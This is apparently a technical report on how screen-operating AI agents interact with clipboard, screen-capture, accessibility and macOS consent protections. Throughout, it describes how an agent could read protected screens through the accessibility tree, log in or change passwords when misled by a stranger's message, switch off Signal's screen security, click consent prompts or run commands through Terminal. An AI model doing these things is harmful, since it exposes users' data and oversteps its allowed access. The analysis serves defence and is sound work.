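An agent that enters text by pasting may also leave that text on the clipboard. Suppose the agent has just pasted the booking code, and the user then asks it to collect a daily reward in the game. When the agent opens the game, the game gets focus and can read the code. Android may show a message, but only after the game has read the code. On an iPhone, the user would have to give permission first, unless they had already allowed the game to paste. On a Mac, the game could have read the code as soon as the agent copied it, before the agent switched to the game.

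The agent could also leave more sensitive text on the clipboard than a booking code, such as a home address or a bank account number. The text can stay there until another copy replaces it or Android clears it. A clipboard manager may keep it longer, since these programs save a history of what the user copied. On a Mac, copied text can also reach the user's other devices, although Apple lets developers keep it on the current one.

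Agents can also overwrite something the user meant to paste. OpenAI suggests running Codex in the background while the user works on something else. If an agent copies an account number just before the user presses Command+V in a chat, the user may paste it into the message. Similarly, if the user copies part of a private message just before the agent pastes, the agent might enter that text in a web form.

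A malicious app could cause such a mix-up deliberately. Any sandboxed Mac app can change the clipboard, so it could replace an account number between the agent's copy and paste. Android has a similar weakness, because its focus rule was designed to limit reading, and Android Developers warns that a copy by any app replaces the previous contents. Unless the agent compares the pasted number with the original before pressing "Pay", it could send the money to the wrong account.

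Typing avoids these problems, as long as the agent doesn't send the text through an unprotected broadcast. If an agent has to paste, it can mark the text as sensitive and clear the clipboard immediately afterward. For phones older than Android 10, Android Developers offers sample code that clears the clipboard after five seconds. Clearing would still delete anything the user had copied earlier. The agent could save that text first and put it back, but it would have to read the user's clipboard to do so.

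## Password fields and screens protected from capture

An agent has to read a booking code before typing or pasting it elsewhere. Apps can sometimes prevent this by masking text, blanking a window in screenshots, or hiding it from accessibility services. These protections often work against an agent that relies on the channel they block. But most of them block only reading, so an agent may still be able to tap and type on a screen it can't see.

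### Masked password fields

A password field shows dots in place of the characters so that people can't read the password over the user's shoulder. The dots work just as well against an agent that takes screenshots, because the password isn't in the image. Android can briefly show each character as the user types it, so frequent screenshots might catch part of a password. If the password is already filled in, the agent sees only dots.

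Masking has worked less well against accessibility services. Kalysch and colleagues captured typed credentials from accessibility events in most of the apps they tested, though current versions of Android may expose less. A service might still be able to work out a password from the keys the user presses on the on-screen keyboard.

Many login screens also have a button that reveals the password. An agent can press it, which turns off masking, and read the password in the next screenshot. It might do this after a failed login to check for a typing mistake, as people often do. But it may then send the screenshot, including the password, to a model service.

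### Using a password without seeing it

Suppose the airline app has logged the user out before the agent can enter the booking code. The agent taps the password field, accepts the phone's prompt to fill in the saved login, and presses "Log in". Masking keeps the password out of the screenshots, but the agent can now use the account.

A login screen is meant to keep strangers out, so an agent that logs in at the owner's request hasn't defeated it. But if a stranger's message tricks the agent into logging in, the check fails, because the agent passes it on the stranger's behalf with a password that neither the agent nor the stranger has seen. Requiring a fingerprint before the phone fills in the password would prevent this.

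According to *Android's Agentic Future*, Google's assistant, Gemini, can connect to Google's autofill service only if the user opts in. Google also says that Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control when a task involves entering a password or payment details, signing in, or creating an account. Google tells users to enter such details in the app, not in the chat with Gemini. These limits are part of Gemini, not the password field, so another agent could ignore them.

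An attacker can also benefit from an agent that writes to a password field without reading it. A misled agent could open the airline app's "Change password" page and enter a password the attacker chose. If the page asks for the current password, autofill might supply it, so the attacker wouldn't need to know it.

### FLAG_SECURE on Android

FLAG_SECURE protects a whole window. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* explains that the flag tells Android not to allow screenshots of the window or show it on a non-secure display, such as a TV. Banking apps and password managers are typical users. The flag also blanks any picture captured when the app goes into the background.

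Android's SurfaceFlinger component combines the windows on a screen into one image. xckevin's *Android Secure Surfaces* reports that SurfaceFlinger replaces protected windows with black in screenshots and screen recordings. If a bank app marks its window as protected, an agent that takes ordinary screenshots sees a black rectangle instead of the balance. The guarantee holds even if that agent presses a "show password" button, because the revealed password is also blacked out in its screenshots.

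Some phones may enforce the flag less reliably. xckevin, who has built screenshot protection for financial apps, once saw a screen recorder capture part of a protected interface because of how the phone combined protected and ordinary windows. When the display hardware can't combine them all, the graphics processor takes over, and some manufacturers' software has leaked protected content at that point. This is the account of one developer, who doesn't name the phones.

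Manufacturer software may also be exempt. The Android Open Source Project's *画面読み取りの制限*, its guide to restrictions on screen reading, describes the CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT permission. Until Android 9, a manufacturer could give this permission to any privileged app. Since Android 10, only apps with the operating system's signature can capture the screen without the user's consent. A manufacturer that signs an assistant to let it inject taps could therefore also let it capture protected windows.

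#### The tree and input stay open

The best evidence on what FLAG_SECURE does not block comes from companies that let developers test apps on remote phones. Like an agent, these developers have to operate a phone through a picture of its screen.

Kobiton's *Android FAQs* says that a screen protected by FLAG_SECURE may appear black, but that customers can still inspect its elements. Micro Focus' *Android secure layout* recommends a similar workaround for developers who can't remove the flag, which is to turn on an accessibility inspector, find the button they need in its list of elements, and press it from there. The banking trojan Sturnus also exploits this access to screen elements. An agent that reads the accessibility tree may therefore be able to read a bank balance despite FLAG_SECURE.

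A screen protected from capture can still accept injected input. Kobiton describes a passcode screen that turns black during a remote session on Android 12 and later. The customer copies the passcode from the session details and sends it to the phone with an ADB text command, followed by the code for the Enter key. The phone accepts both, although the customer can't see the screen. An agent that uses ADB could do the same if it knew the passcode.

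A black screen still stops many agents, because they need a screenshot to find the next button. That may be less of an obstacle on newer phones. In Micro Focus' remote view, a protected window hides the whole screen on Android 12 or 13, but only the protected parts on Android 14 and later. Developers can also protect a small area themselves. Android's source code includes a setting that, according to e Foundation's copy, keeps a single drawing surface out of screenshots. Hiding only a card number is more convenient for the user, but it leaves the "Pay" button visible to an agent.

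### What Computer Control sees in a protected window

Android's guide to Computer Control doesn't mention windows with FLAG_SECURE, so it is unclear whether an assistant can see them.

The public source code doesn't settle the question either. Komsiyski's *ComputerControl display creation and screenshot API* added the function that takes the screenshots. The function returns the virtual display's latest image, or nothing if none is available. It doesn't check for protected windows itself, but Android could already have blanked them when it drew the image.

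Whether an agent using Computer Control can see windows protected by FLAG_SECURE probably depends on whether Android treats its virtual display as secure, because the flag keeps windows off only non-secure displays. utzcoz describes the display as "trusted", but e Foundation's copy of the Android code checks that property separately. To create a secure display, an app needs special permission or the user's consent to screen capture. The e Foundation code exempts the operating system from this rule. Because the operating system creates the display for Computer Control, it could make the display secure even if the assistant had no such permission.

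When a protected window appears on a virtual device, Android notifies the device's owner and in some cases blocks the window, according to aospbooks' *CompanionDeviceManager and Virtual Devices*. In e Foundation's copy of the code, Android also sends a notice when the window is gone, and it skips its checks for protected windows if the display is secure. Neither notice indicates what a screenshot would contain.

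If the display is secure, the assistant's screenshot could include the bank balance. Otherwise, the assistant should get a blank image, or the protected window may not open at all. Someone with a supported phone could test this by opening a protected test app during a session and checking the screenshot, though the result might not apply to every manufacturer or Android version. Without such a test, there is no basis for saying that FLAG_SECURE prevents Computer Control from capturing protected windows.

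Computer Control's command for inserting text can also replace what is already in the field and press Enter, and utzcoz mentions no exception for password fields or protected windows.

### accessibilityDataSensitive

accessibilityDataSensitive closes part of the gap that FLAG_SECURE leaves in the accessibility tree, because it stops services without the accessibility-tool label from reading or operating a marked view. Android Developers recommends it for login pages, payment flows and any view that shows personal or financial data.

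Marking a screen as sensitive is the only protection in this group designed to block both reading and input. If the airline app marks its payment screen this way, the guarantee holds against an agent without the label. The agent can't find or press the "Pay" button through the tree. It probably can't tap the button's coordinates through the accessibility service either, since Google presents the setting as a defense against malware that injects touches.

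Google's description of the setting doesn't mention screenshots, so an app also needs FLAG_SECURE to hide a balance from both the accessibility tree and screenshots. The setting doesn't appear to block taps from ADB or Computer Control either, so an agent could find the "Pay" button in an ADB screenshot and tap its coordinates.

Some apps got this protection without any work by their developers. According to Android Developers, Android automatically treats views as sensitive if they use filterTouchesWhenObscured, an older setting that guards against deceptive overlays (tapjacking) by discarding touches that pass through another app's window. Android Developers quotes Vladimir Kozhevnikov, an engineer at the financial company Revolut, who welcomed the new setting because Revolut had been maintaining its own defense against accessibility malware.

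#### Who gets the tool label

The protection depends on how well Google stops apps from falsely claiming to be accessibility tools. According to Android Developers, Google Play will reject such apps, and Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, will block them on users' phones. Play Protect matters more for malware, which often comes from outside the store.

Both checks require Google to recognize the false claim, and a phone without Google's services has neither. A genuine accessibility tool also keeps its access after it gains AI features. If a screen reader with an approved label added an agent, accessibilityDataSensitive wouldn't hide a payment screen from that agent, even if a message on another screen had misled it.

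### Secure fields on iPhones

iOS leaves the contents of secure text fields out of screenshots and screen recordings. A capture of a login page can therefore show the page without the password, or even the dots. As on Android, this protects the password from view and does nothing to stop software from entering one.

Protecting a whole screen is harder on an iPhone. According to Signal's *Screen Security*, the messaging app's Android setting is called "Screen Security", while its iPhone setting, "Hide Screen in App Switcher", covers messages with a blue screen when the user switches apps. The iPhone setting wouldn't protect against an agent operating Signal, because the agent would have the app open.

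The few iPhone agents that work through Apple's developer tools may also get a list of the elements on the screen. It is unclear how much those tools reveal about a secure field, particularly after someone presses "show password".

### Secure event input on Macs

On Macs, a protection called secure event input stops other programs from receiving keystrokes while a user types a password into an app, so a program that monitors keystrokes can't record the password.

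Apple's standard password field turns on secure keyboard entry automatically. Tenable's *CVE-2006-1439* records an old bug in which the field sometimes failed to turn it back on, so other apps could monitor what the user typed. Apps can also turn it on themselves, and JetBrains' *setSecureKeyboardEntryEnabled* advises them to turn it off as soon as they no longer need it.

The guarantee holds against a keylogger, but an agent rarely needs to record keystrokes because it can read the screen. Automox's *Enable Secure Keyboard Entry*, which covers the same feature in the Mac's Terminal app, says the feature also stops screen recorders from capturing what the user types. That is doubtful, because the feature withholds keyboard events, and a command that Terminal displays should still appear in a screenshot.

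Secure event input may disrupt an agent's keystrokes, although none of these descriptions indicates that it blocks them. In an unanswered question on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer reports that when one app launched another during secure input, the new app opened in the background and the first app kept the focus. If that is normal, an agent that opens the chat app and starts typing might enter its message in the password field.

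Secure input also causes trouble for ordinary tools such as TextExpander, which has to monitor typing to replace short abbreviations with longer text. In *kCGSSessionSecureInputPID wrong when secure event input enabled from background app*, on Open Radar, TextExpander's developer complains that when Chrome turned on secure input while another app was active, macOS could identify the wrong app as the cause. Users quit that app, found that the problem remained, and blamed TextExpander.

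### Signal, Recall and Windows

Windows lets an app control where the contents of its window appear. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes three options. The app can allow the window everywhere, show it only on a monitor so that captures contain an empty window, or leave it out of captures entirely. Microsoft's *New ways to do screen capture* (2019) explains that the company added the last option because a black rectangle in the capture isn't always desirable, for instance when a developer wants to keep an app's recording buttons out of a video.

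In 2025, Signal began hiding its window from all screenshots on Windows 11 by default to keep private messages out of Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after heavy criticism, and later brought it back with changes. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) wrote for Signal that the new version still put private messages at risk and gave app developers no precise way to exclude them. IOActive (2026) confirmed from Signal's code that the app uses the Windows option that removes its window from captures.

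The option to protect a window from capture works against Recall as long as Microsoft continues to respect it. Microsoft warns that, unlike a security feature or digital rights management (DRM), the option isn't guaranteed to strictly protect a window, since someone could photograph the screen, for example. IOActive's *The DRM Flag That Isn't DRM* points out that another Microsoft document describes the option as DRM, which could lead developers to expect more protection than Microsoft promises.

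A Windows agent that relies on screenshots may not detect Signal's window. If the capture leaves that window out, the agent could try to click a button in the window behind it, and the click would land in Signal.

An agent may also be able to turn the protection off. It can't do this directly, because only the program that owns a window can change where the window's contents appear. But Signal has a "Screen security" switch in its privacy settings for users who need screenshots. According to jlund, turning it off brings up a warning that the user must confirm. The warning prevents accidents, but an agent that finds both buttons through the accessibility tree could press them, and Signal would then appear in the next screenshot.

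### Protection depends on the developer

FLAG_SECURE, accessibilityDataSensitive and the Windows option work only if a developer turns them on. *Android AI UX is great until it leaks your data* (Lodge, 2025) describes what can happen without such protection. Lodge, a security tester, was checking his balance in the banking app Monzo when he held his thumb too long at the bottom of the screen and accidentally started Circle to Search, an Android feature that analyzes whatever is on the display. After one more accidental tap, Gemini told him his balance and where he had made his last purchase.

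The Monzo screen didn't use FLAG_SECURE, which would have blocked Circle to Search. Lodge had never considered a missing flag a serious weakness in most apps, because a screenshot usually stayed on the phone. He reconsidered because Circle to Search can send the screen to Google. An agent increases the risk further because it takes screenshots throughout a task, not only when a user triggers one by accident.

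Even careful developers can leave a window unprotected. CommonsWare's *PSA* (2016) found that some interface elements open in their own windows, which don't inherit the flag from the screen behind them, so their contents appeared in screenshots and recordings. xckevin still warns developers to protect dialogs and pop-ups separately, and recalls that a new page once went out without the flag because someone forgot it. In the bank app, the account page could be black while the dialog that confirms a transfer still shows the amount and the recipient's name.

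### What hiding content costs

Hiding a screen from software can also hide it from people who use screen readers and magnifiers. jlund acknowledged that Signal's protection might prevent some of these tools from working correctly on Windows, and gave this as a reason for making the protection easy to switch off. He argued that people shouldn't have to give up accessibility to get privacy, and that system makers should let apps block access by AI features specifically.

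On Android, FLAG_SECURE avoids much of this problem by leaving the accessibility tree open, so a blind user can still hear their bank balance. But malware and agents can read the tree too. Shutting them out while keeping it open to blind users requires a way to decide which services are there to help disabled people, and the tool label is used for this.

Useful services without the label lose access. In a question reproduced by coderapp, a developer found that entire windows had disappeared from their accessibility service. The apps had applied the older tapjacking protection to the whole window, so Android treated everything in it as sensitive. The apps' developers may only have wanted to block deceptive overlays, and may not know that they also shut out automation tools and assistants.

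Blocking screenshots can inconvenience users without disabilities too. Lodge copied his own card details from the preview Android shows when a user switches apps. FLAG_SECURE would have blanked that preview. If the bank app in the booking example hid every screen, the user couldn't ask an agent to check whether the airline had issued a refund, even if they were happy for the agent to see that one payment.

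The table shows what each protection blocks:

| Protection | Reading by pixels | Reading by tree | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked password field | Blocks the password until someone reveals it | Uncertain; older Android versions leaked typed passwords | Doesn't block |
| FLAG_SECURE | Blocks ordinary captures; unknown for Computer Control | Doesn't block | Doesn't block |
| accessibilityDataSensitive | Doesn't block | Blocks services without the tool label | Blocks services without the tool label, but probably not ADB or Computer Control |
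| Secure text field on iPhones | Blocks the field's contents | Unclear | Doesn't block |
| Secure event input on Macs | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Stops other programs from reading keystrokes, but apparently not from sending them |
| Windows display affinity | Blocks captures, without a guarantee | Doesn't block | Doesn't block |

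## The macOS consents for accessibility and screen recording

On a Mac, software can't capture the screen or click in other apps until the user allows it. A subsystem called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) records these decisions, along with those about the camera, contacts, calendars, photos and files. A screen-operating agent usually needs two consents, one for accessibility and one for screen recording. Both work as intended, but they are so broad that an agent with both can get around many of TCC's narrower consents by opening Apple's own apps.

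### How TCC records a decision

When an app tries to use the microphone, macOS sends a message to a background program called tccd. *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*, from wts.dev, explains that tccd stores users' decisions in a database called TCC.db. Each row contains the app, the user's answer and the service the app requested, which is a protected capability or type of data, such as the microphone or the calendar. Objective-See, which makes security tools for Macs, found more than 100 service names inside tccd.

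Malware can try to edit the consent database instead of asking the user. Objective-See describes an old example, ColdRoot, which tried to add its own accessibility consent when macOS still left the file unprotected. Apple later protected it, and since macOS 27 apps can't access the user's database directly. A commenter on *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that the database is still writable when System Integrity Protection, which guards the system's own files, is turned off. Most Mac malware simply gets the user to click "Allow".

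TCC also has to recognize the app the next time it runs, and it can't rely on the name alone because malware could use the same one. According to *macOS permissions*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, TCC links each consent to the app's code signature, its bundle identifier (an internal name such as ai.openclaw.mac) and its location on the disk. The code signature lets macOS check who signed the app and whether anyone has changed it since. If any of the three changes, macOS may treat the app as new, so developers who build OpenClaw without a stable signing certificate lose their consents with every new build.

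### Separate services for seeing, clicking and listening

Several TCC services control what an agent can do on macOS. In *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer called Quinn distinguishes three that are easy to confuse. PostEvent lets a program send clicks and keystrokes, and ListenEvent lets it monitor the user's. Accessibility is meant for assistive products and covers much more, including examining the interfaces of other apps. Taking screenshots requires another service, so OpenClaw can sometimes capture the screen but not click on it.

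System Settings lists both the PostEvent and Accessibility permissions under "Accessibility", so a user can't tell from the heading whether a program can only click and type or can also read other apps' windows.

The distinction matters in the Mac App Store, where every app must use the App Sandbox. Quinn says the Accessibility functions don't work in the sandbox, but posting events does. A store app could inject clicks, then, but it would need screenshots to find what to click. Apple's reviewers might still reject it. They twice rejected the clipboard manager in the thread for using accessibility features for something other than accessibility, although it only needed to press Command+V.

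These are the main services that matter for an agent:

| TCC service | Name in System Settings | What it allows | What one consent covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Accessibility, renamed in macOS 27 | Reading and operating other apps' interfaces | Every app |
| PostEvent | The same | Sending clicks and keystrokes | Every app |
| ListenEvent | Input Monitoring | Monitoring the keyboard, mouse and trackpad | Every app |
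| ScreenCapture | Screen & System Audio Recording | Capturing the screen and sound | Every app |
| AppleEvents | Automation | Sending commands to another app | One receiving app |
| AddressBook, Calendar, Photos | Contacts, Calendars, Photos | Requesting that data from macOS | One type of data |
| SystemPolicyAllFiles | Full Disk Access | Opening files, including those of Mail and Messages | All the user's files |

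### Consent for one pair of apps

Apple Events are commands that one Mac app sends to another, often from a script. They predate Mac OS X, but apps have needed the user's consent to send them only since macOS 10.14. According to wts.dev, Apple chose to ask for this consent separately for each receiving app, rather than once for all of them, and TCC.db has an extra column to record which app the user approved. Companies that set these consents in advance also have to identify the receiving app and its code signature, as Microsoft's *macOSPrivacyAccessControlItem resource type* describes.

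If the agent in the booking example used Apple Events, it would need one consent for the chat app and another for the airline app. Neither would let it control the bank app. An agent that worked with 20 apps would need 20 consents, and the user could refuse any of them.

An agent needs one consent for accessibility and one for screen recording, however many apps it uses. These consents also cover apps that the user installs later. The agent therefore gets access to the bank app too, as an Android accessibility service does, unless the agent's maker adds a separate approval for each app.

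Agents read and control the screen because this works with almost any app. They can't simply switch to Apple Events, because an app responds only to the commands its developer has built in. An Apple Events consent can also be broad, since it covers whatever commands the receiving app accepts, but it does limit which apps the agent can reach.

### What the narrower consents still protect

A user can allow accessibility and screen recording for an agent but deny it access to Contacts. TCC then blocks the agent's requests to macOS for the address book, but the agent can still read a phone number on the screen in Apple's Contacts app. An agent on a phone can similarly use another app's permission.

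The Contacts consent therefore doesn't keep the agent from reading the user's contacts, even though macOS still enforces it. The same is true of the consents for Calendar, Photos and Reminders. The accessibility and screen-recording consents do hold, because the user deliberately gave the agent the access that those consents control.

In *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, Apple warns users who give apps this access that they "also give them access to your contacts, calendar, and other information". The macOS 11 version of the page has almost the same warning, so Apple was describing the problem years before AI agents became common. But a user who grants accessibility access from an alert may never read the help page, and may reasonably assume that a separate Contacts switch protects their contacts.

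An agent without access to the Documents folder can similarly open a document in Pages and read it there. It could also use Finder to copy the document to a folder that TCC doesn't protect. If macOS then lets the agent open the copy, the agent gets the whole file without reading it one screen at a time.

The Accessibility consent also weakens Input Monitoring. Quinn points out that Apple's most convenient function for monitoring input across the Mac requires Accessibility, not Input Monitoring. An agent with Accessibility could therefore record what the user types even if its Input Monitoring switch is off, except while secure event input is on.

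The narrower consents still prevent the agent from quickly copying data in the background, as private storage does on a phone, but they don't stop it from getting a particular phone number.

### Choosing a file counts as consent

macOS doesn't always show a TCC prompt, because it treats some actions as evidence of what the user wants. If the user selects a file in an app's Open panel, which a separate system process runs, the app can read that file without a TCC check. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) demonstrates this with an app that lets the user choose a folder and displays text from a file inside it. According to a second *Privacy* article from The Eclectic Light Company (2026), the same mechanism covers dragging a file into an app, double-clicking a document and using the Open Recent command.

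An agent can do all of these. Suppose the user has denied a note-taking app access to Documents, and then asks an agent to add travel plans to their notes. The agent might press "Open" in the app and select a file from Documents. The app would then receive a file from a folder the user had denied it access to.

Neither article describes a check on whether a person or a program made the selection. If macOS accepts an injected click as the selection, the guarantee fails, because the agent has made the choice that macOS takes as evidence of the user's intent. The user may not find out from System Settings, because an app can have access to a protected folder through an Open panel while its switch for that folder is still off.

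### Can an agent approve more consents?

An agent that could press "Allow" on TCC's prompts could give itself access to Contacts, Full Disk Access or any other permission it needed. Apple has been trying to prevent this since at least 2017, when macOS 10.13 began to reject software-generated clicks on the prompt for approving kernel extensions.

The early protections could be bypassed. In 2018, Patrick Wardle, the founder of Objective-See, showed that macOS could treat two consecutive "mouse down" events from software as a real click. Apple blocked software-generated clicks more broadly in macOS 10.14 but exempted some existing apps. In 2019, Wardle showed that malware could add a plug-in to one of these apps, the VLC media player, and use it to click on security prompts. This worked because macOS checked which app sent the click but not whether all of the app's files were intact.

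Apple's protection has since improved. OpenAI says that Codex can't approve security and privacy prompts or authenticate as an administrator, but it doesn't explain whether macOS blocks Codex's clicks or Codex itself refuses to make them. Only a block in macOS would apply to other agents too.

Users can also grant most consents with a switch in System Settings, without answering a prompt. Apple's *App privacy access settings* notes that some of these switches require administrator privileges, so an agent without the password can't change them. An agent that can operate System Settings might be able to turn on the others, unless macOS also rejects its clicks there.

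If an injected click did work, security software might not notice. macOS 15.4 added a notification that security tools can receive when a TCC consent changes. When Objective-See turned on Full Disk Access in System Settings, the notification listed the reason as a user change and the source as System Settings. An agent's change would probably look the same, because the agent would use the same switch.

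OpenClaw leaves these decisions to the user. When the agent needs a missing permission, the command stops and a card appears in the conversation with options to request access or open System Settings. The agent tries again only after the user confirms. If the user has refused screen recording, macOS doesn't show the prompt again, so the agent can't pressure them with repeated prompts.

### A prompt with the wrong app's name

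Keeping agents away from a consent prompt helps only if the person answering it can trust it. Before macOS 15.5, a flaw called CVE-2025-31250 let one app open a prompt in the name of a second app and apply the user's answer to a third. In the simplest attack, the first and third apps were the same malicious program.

wts.dev traced the flaw to the part of tccd that handled Apple Events consents. A request to it identified the app in two separate fields. tccd used one to find the name for the prompt and the other to decide which app would get the consent, but it never checked that they matched. A malicious app could put Voice Memos in the first field and itself in the second. The same function also accepted requests for some other services, including the camera and microphone, if the sender left the receiving app blank.

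The attack depended on good timing. A microphone prompt from Voice Memos would look odd while the user was reading email, but it would not look odd right after they had opened Voice Memos. Mac apps can often detect which app is in front, so a malicious one could wait until the prompt would fit what the user was doing.

An agent could unintentionally make the timing easier. If the user asked it to record a memo, the agent would open Voice Memos and the false prompt would appear. The agent couldn't press "Allow", so it would ask the user for help. The user would see the name of the app they expected and approve the malicious one, so blocking the agent's clicks wouldn't prevent this.

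wts.dev also describes a larger attack, in which a malicious app could have used a false prompt in the name of System Settings to get the user's consent to administer the computer. If the app also had root access, it could have moved the user's home folder and substituted its own TCC database.

Apple had fixed the flaw in macOS 15.5 by the time wts.dev published the details. It released updates for macOS 13 and 14 the same day, but without the fix. Apple later confirmed that it wouldn't fix those versions, so Macs that still run them remain vulnerable.

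### One consent for every script

Even an accurate prompt can name a program that can run much more than the user realizes. Many agents are written in JavaScript and run by Node, a program that can also run unrelated scripts. If the user grants accessibility to Node, TCC applies the permission to Node, not just to the script that needed it. OpenClaw warns that any JavaScript package launched through the same copy of Node may then be able to control the Mac.

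A user might install an agent that runs on Node and turn on accessibility for it. If they later install a JavaScript tool that renames photos, and the same copy of Node runs it, the tool may be able to click in their bank app without another prompt. Checking the code signature doesn't prevent this, because Node itself hasn't changed.

OpenClaw advises granting accessibility to a signed app with its own bundle identifier and removing any entry for Node from the list. This keeps other scripts from sharing the consent. It doesn't protect against a misled agent, because the agent's code and signature stay the same whatever text it has read.

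Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, causes a similar problem. Command-line tools have no windows, so TCC applies the consents of the app responsible for each tool. For tools that the user runs in Terminal, that app is usually Terminal. Someone who grants Full Disk Access to Terminal for one backup tool also grants it to other tools they run there.

This can also hide which program is using a consent. When Objective-See ran a component of the JokerSpy malware that checks whether it has accessibility access, the macOS notification named Terminal and didn't mention the malware. An agent that can type into Terminal can likewise run commands with Terminal's access. OpenAI prevents Codex from automating terminal apps because automating them could bypass Codex's own security rules.

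### Reminders and missing entries

Users may forget that an agent still has access to their screen, so macOS occasionally reminds them. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reports that early test versions of macOS 15 asked users to reconfirm screen-recording access every week. After people got tired of the prompts, Apple made them monthly before the release. In macOS 15.1, it reduced them further for apps that people use regularly. The software company Nektony (2026) says the reminders were still monthly in macOS 26.

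The reminder states that the app is requesting to "bypass the system private window picker", Apple's tool for choosing what to share. This is accurate but not very helpful to users who have never heard of the picker. The reminder also warns, more clearly, that the app can record personal or sensitive information.

Reminding users less often about apps they use regularly makes sense for a video-call program, which usually records the screen only when the user shares it. An agent may take screenshots whenever it works, so its most frequent users would see the fewest reminders that it can record their screen.

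According to Nektony, no other permission has a timer like this. Accessibility access stays on until something revokes it, so an agent that lost screen recording because the user ignored a reminder could still read other apps through the accessibility tree and press their buttons.

Users must also be able to find the agent in the settings list. In *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, a developer reports that their app disappeared from the accessibility list after an update to macOS 26.1 but kept its access. Quinn confirmed that this version had a serious bug affecting the privacy settings. Until Apple fixed it, an affected user might have thought they had never given the app access.

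### Managed Macs in macOS 27

Companies used to be able to grant software accessibility access on employees' Macs without asking the employees. They did this with a configuration profile, a file of settings that a management service installs. Apple deprecated this ability in macOS 26.2 and removed it in 27.0, according to Apple documentation that Quinn quotes in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*.

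Under the replacement, macOS asks the employee to grant the permissions. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* describes a single prompt that appears when an app first opens and covers all the permissions the company has recommended. The prompt shows the company's name and its reason for recommending them, with "Allow" as the default button. If the employee chooses "Not Now", macOS asks about each permission separately.

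When "Allow" is the default button in a macOS prompt, an agent that is typing as the prompt appears might accept it by accident, because pressing Return normally activates the default button. Apple may block injected keystrokes there, but its description doesn't cover this. OpenClaw's own confirmation windows are safer because they make "Cancel" the default.

Reports from the test versions differed on how the old profiles behaved. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, one team found that macOS 27 beta 5 accepted its profile but ignored the accessibility setting. Another found that its profile worked on a newly erased Mac, but the user could turn the access off. Turning it back on didn't restore it properly in that version, although it did in a later test. Quinn said Apple was still fixing bugs but had intentionally let users turn the access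 off: "We really want the user to be in control here."

In *AppSettings DDM is not working as expected to enable the accessibility permission*, a developer reports that the ordinary accessibility alert still appeared after the user pressed "Allow" in the company's new prompt.

This helps employees whose company wants to install an agent that can read their screen, but it creates a problem for security software that relies on the same permission. *Prepare for the macOS Golden Gate (version 27) accessibility permission change* (Microsoft, 2026) warned customers that employees would be able to turn off accessibility for Microsoft's data-protection software, which uses this access to identify the websites involved in uploads. Without it, Microsoft planned to treat Safari, Chrome and Firefox as unapproved browsers, which could block legitimate uploads.

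The change very likely reached the final release of macOS 27, since Apple intended it and Microsoft prepared its own product for it. On 15 September 2026, the day after the release, an administrator in a discussion started by dmccluskey (2026), *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, suspected that new prompts were appearing because the old accessibility setting had gone. But the clearest reports of employees turning off managed access come from the test versions.

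### From "Accessibility" to "Device Control and Data Access"

Developers testing macOS 27 found that Apple had also renamed the "Accessibility" permission to "Device Control and Data Access". The administrator's post from 15 September uses the new name for the released version, but Apple's help page for macOS 27 still uses "Accessibility".

"Data Access" is a better description of what an agent gets than "Accessibility", which could suggest larger text or a screen reader. The new name at least hints that the permission exposes private information, but one consent still covers every app.

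A test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, splits "Device Control and Data Access" into two permissions, according to *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026). Three days later, Google launched a feature that lets Gemini operate Mac apps. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) also links the split to concern about agents.

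Full Disk Access is also changing. Miller's *Apple says it's tightening macOS privacy controls* (2026) reports that Apple said in October it would tighten this permission because more AI agents were requesting it. AppleInsider's *Apple moves to protect private Mac data from overreaching AI apps* (2026) says Apple wants clearer consent because these apps can reach much more data than users mean to share. Tightening Full Disk Access won't stop an agent from reading messages in the Mail app.

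macOS 27 has already removed one consent prompt that an agent might have tried to answer, the one for opening another developer's app container. The system now refuses by default, and users who want to allow it have to do so in System Settings.

The split in macOS 27.3 could help users who want an agent to press buttons without giving it their data, but how much it helps depends on what Apple counts as data access. If the new permission covers only an agent's direct requests for contacts or files, an agent that can control the Mac and record the screen could still open Contacts and read the address book. To prevent that, macOS would have to keep the agent out of particular apps or hide their contents from it.

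## Desktops that never had strong isolation

A Mac app needs the user's consent to capture the screen or click in other apps, but ordinary Windows programs and programs on many Linux desktops don't. An agent on those systems bypasses very little app isolation because little exists. It can still do more damage than an agent on a phone, since it often has access to the user's files and a command line as well as the screen.

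### Separate users, shared programs

Windows and Linux both inherited a design for computers that several people share. Each person has an account, and each file has rules about which accounts may open it. Programs don't have their own accounts in this design, so they get the full rights of whoever started them.

Microsoft's criteria for fixing Windows flaws reflect this design. The company intends to fix any flaw that lets one user reach another user's data without authorization, or lets one logon session tamper with another. It also intends to keep an "unauthorized" process out of other processes, but it doesn't say what "unauthorized" means when the same user started both programs. In practice, Windows normally lets a program read the memory of the same user's other ordinary programs.

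The Windows User Account Control (UAC) prompt, which asks for an administrator's approval, doesn't separate these programs either. UAC guards against unwanted changes to the whole system. A program can read the user's own documents without administrator rights, so no prompt appears. Microsoft classes UAC as an extra layer of defense and doesn't promise security updates for ways around it.

### What a Windows program can do without asking

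Suppose the user in the booking example has the chat app, the bank app and the game installed as ordinary desktop programs on a Windows PC. The game can open the chat app's message file because both programs run under the same account. Encryption helps only if the chat app keeps the key where the game can't get it. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) acknowledges that a program with the user's privileges can give itself access to the user's information without consent.

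The game can also take screenshots, read the clipboard and send keystrokes to other programs. Windows has standard functions for all three and doesn't ask the user first. The game can't capture windows that block screenshots, such as Signal's, or send keystrokes to programs that run with higher privileges.

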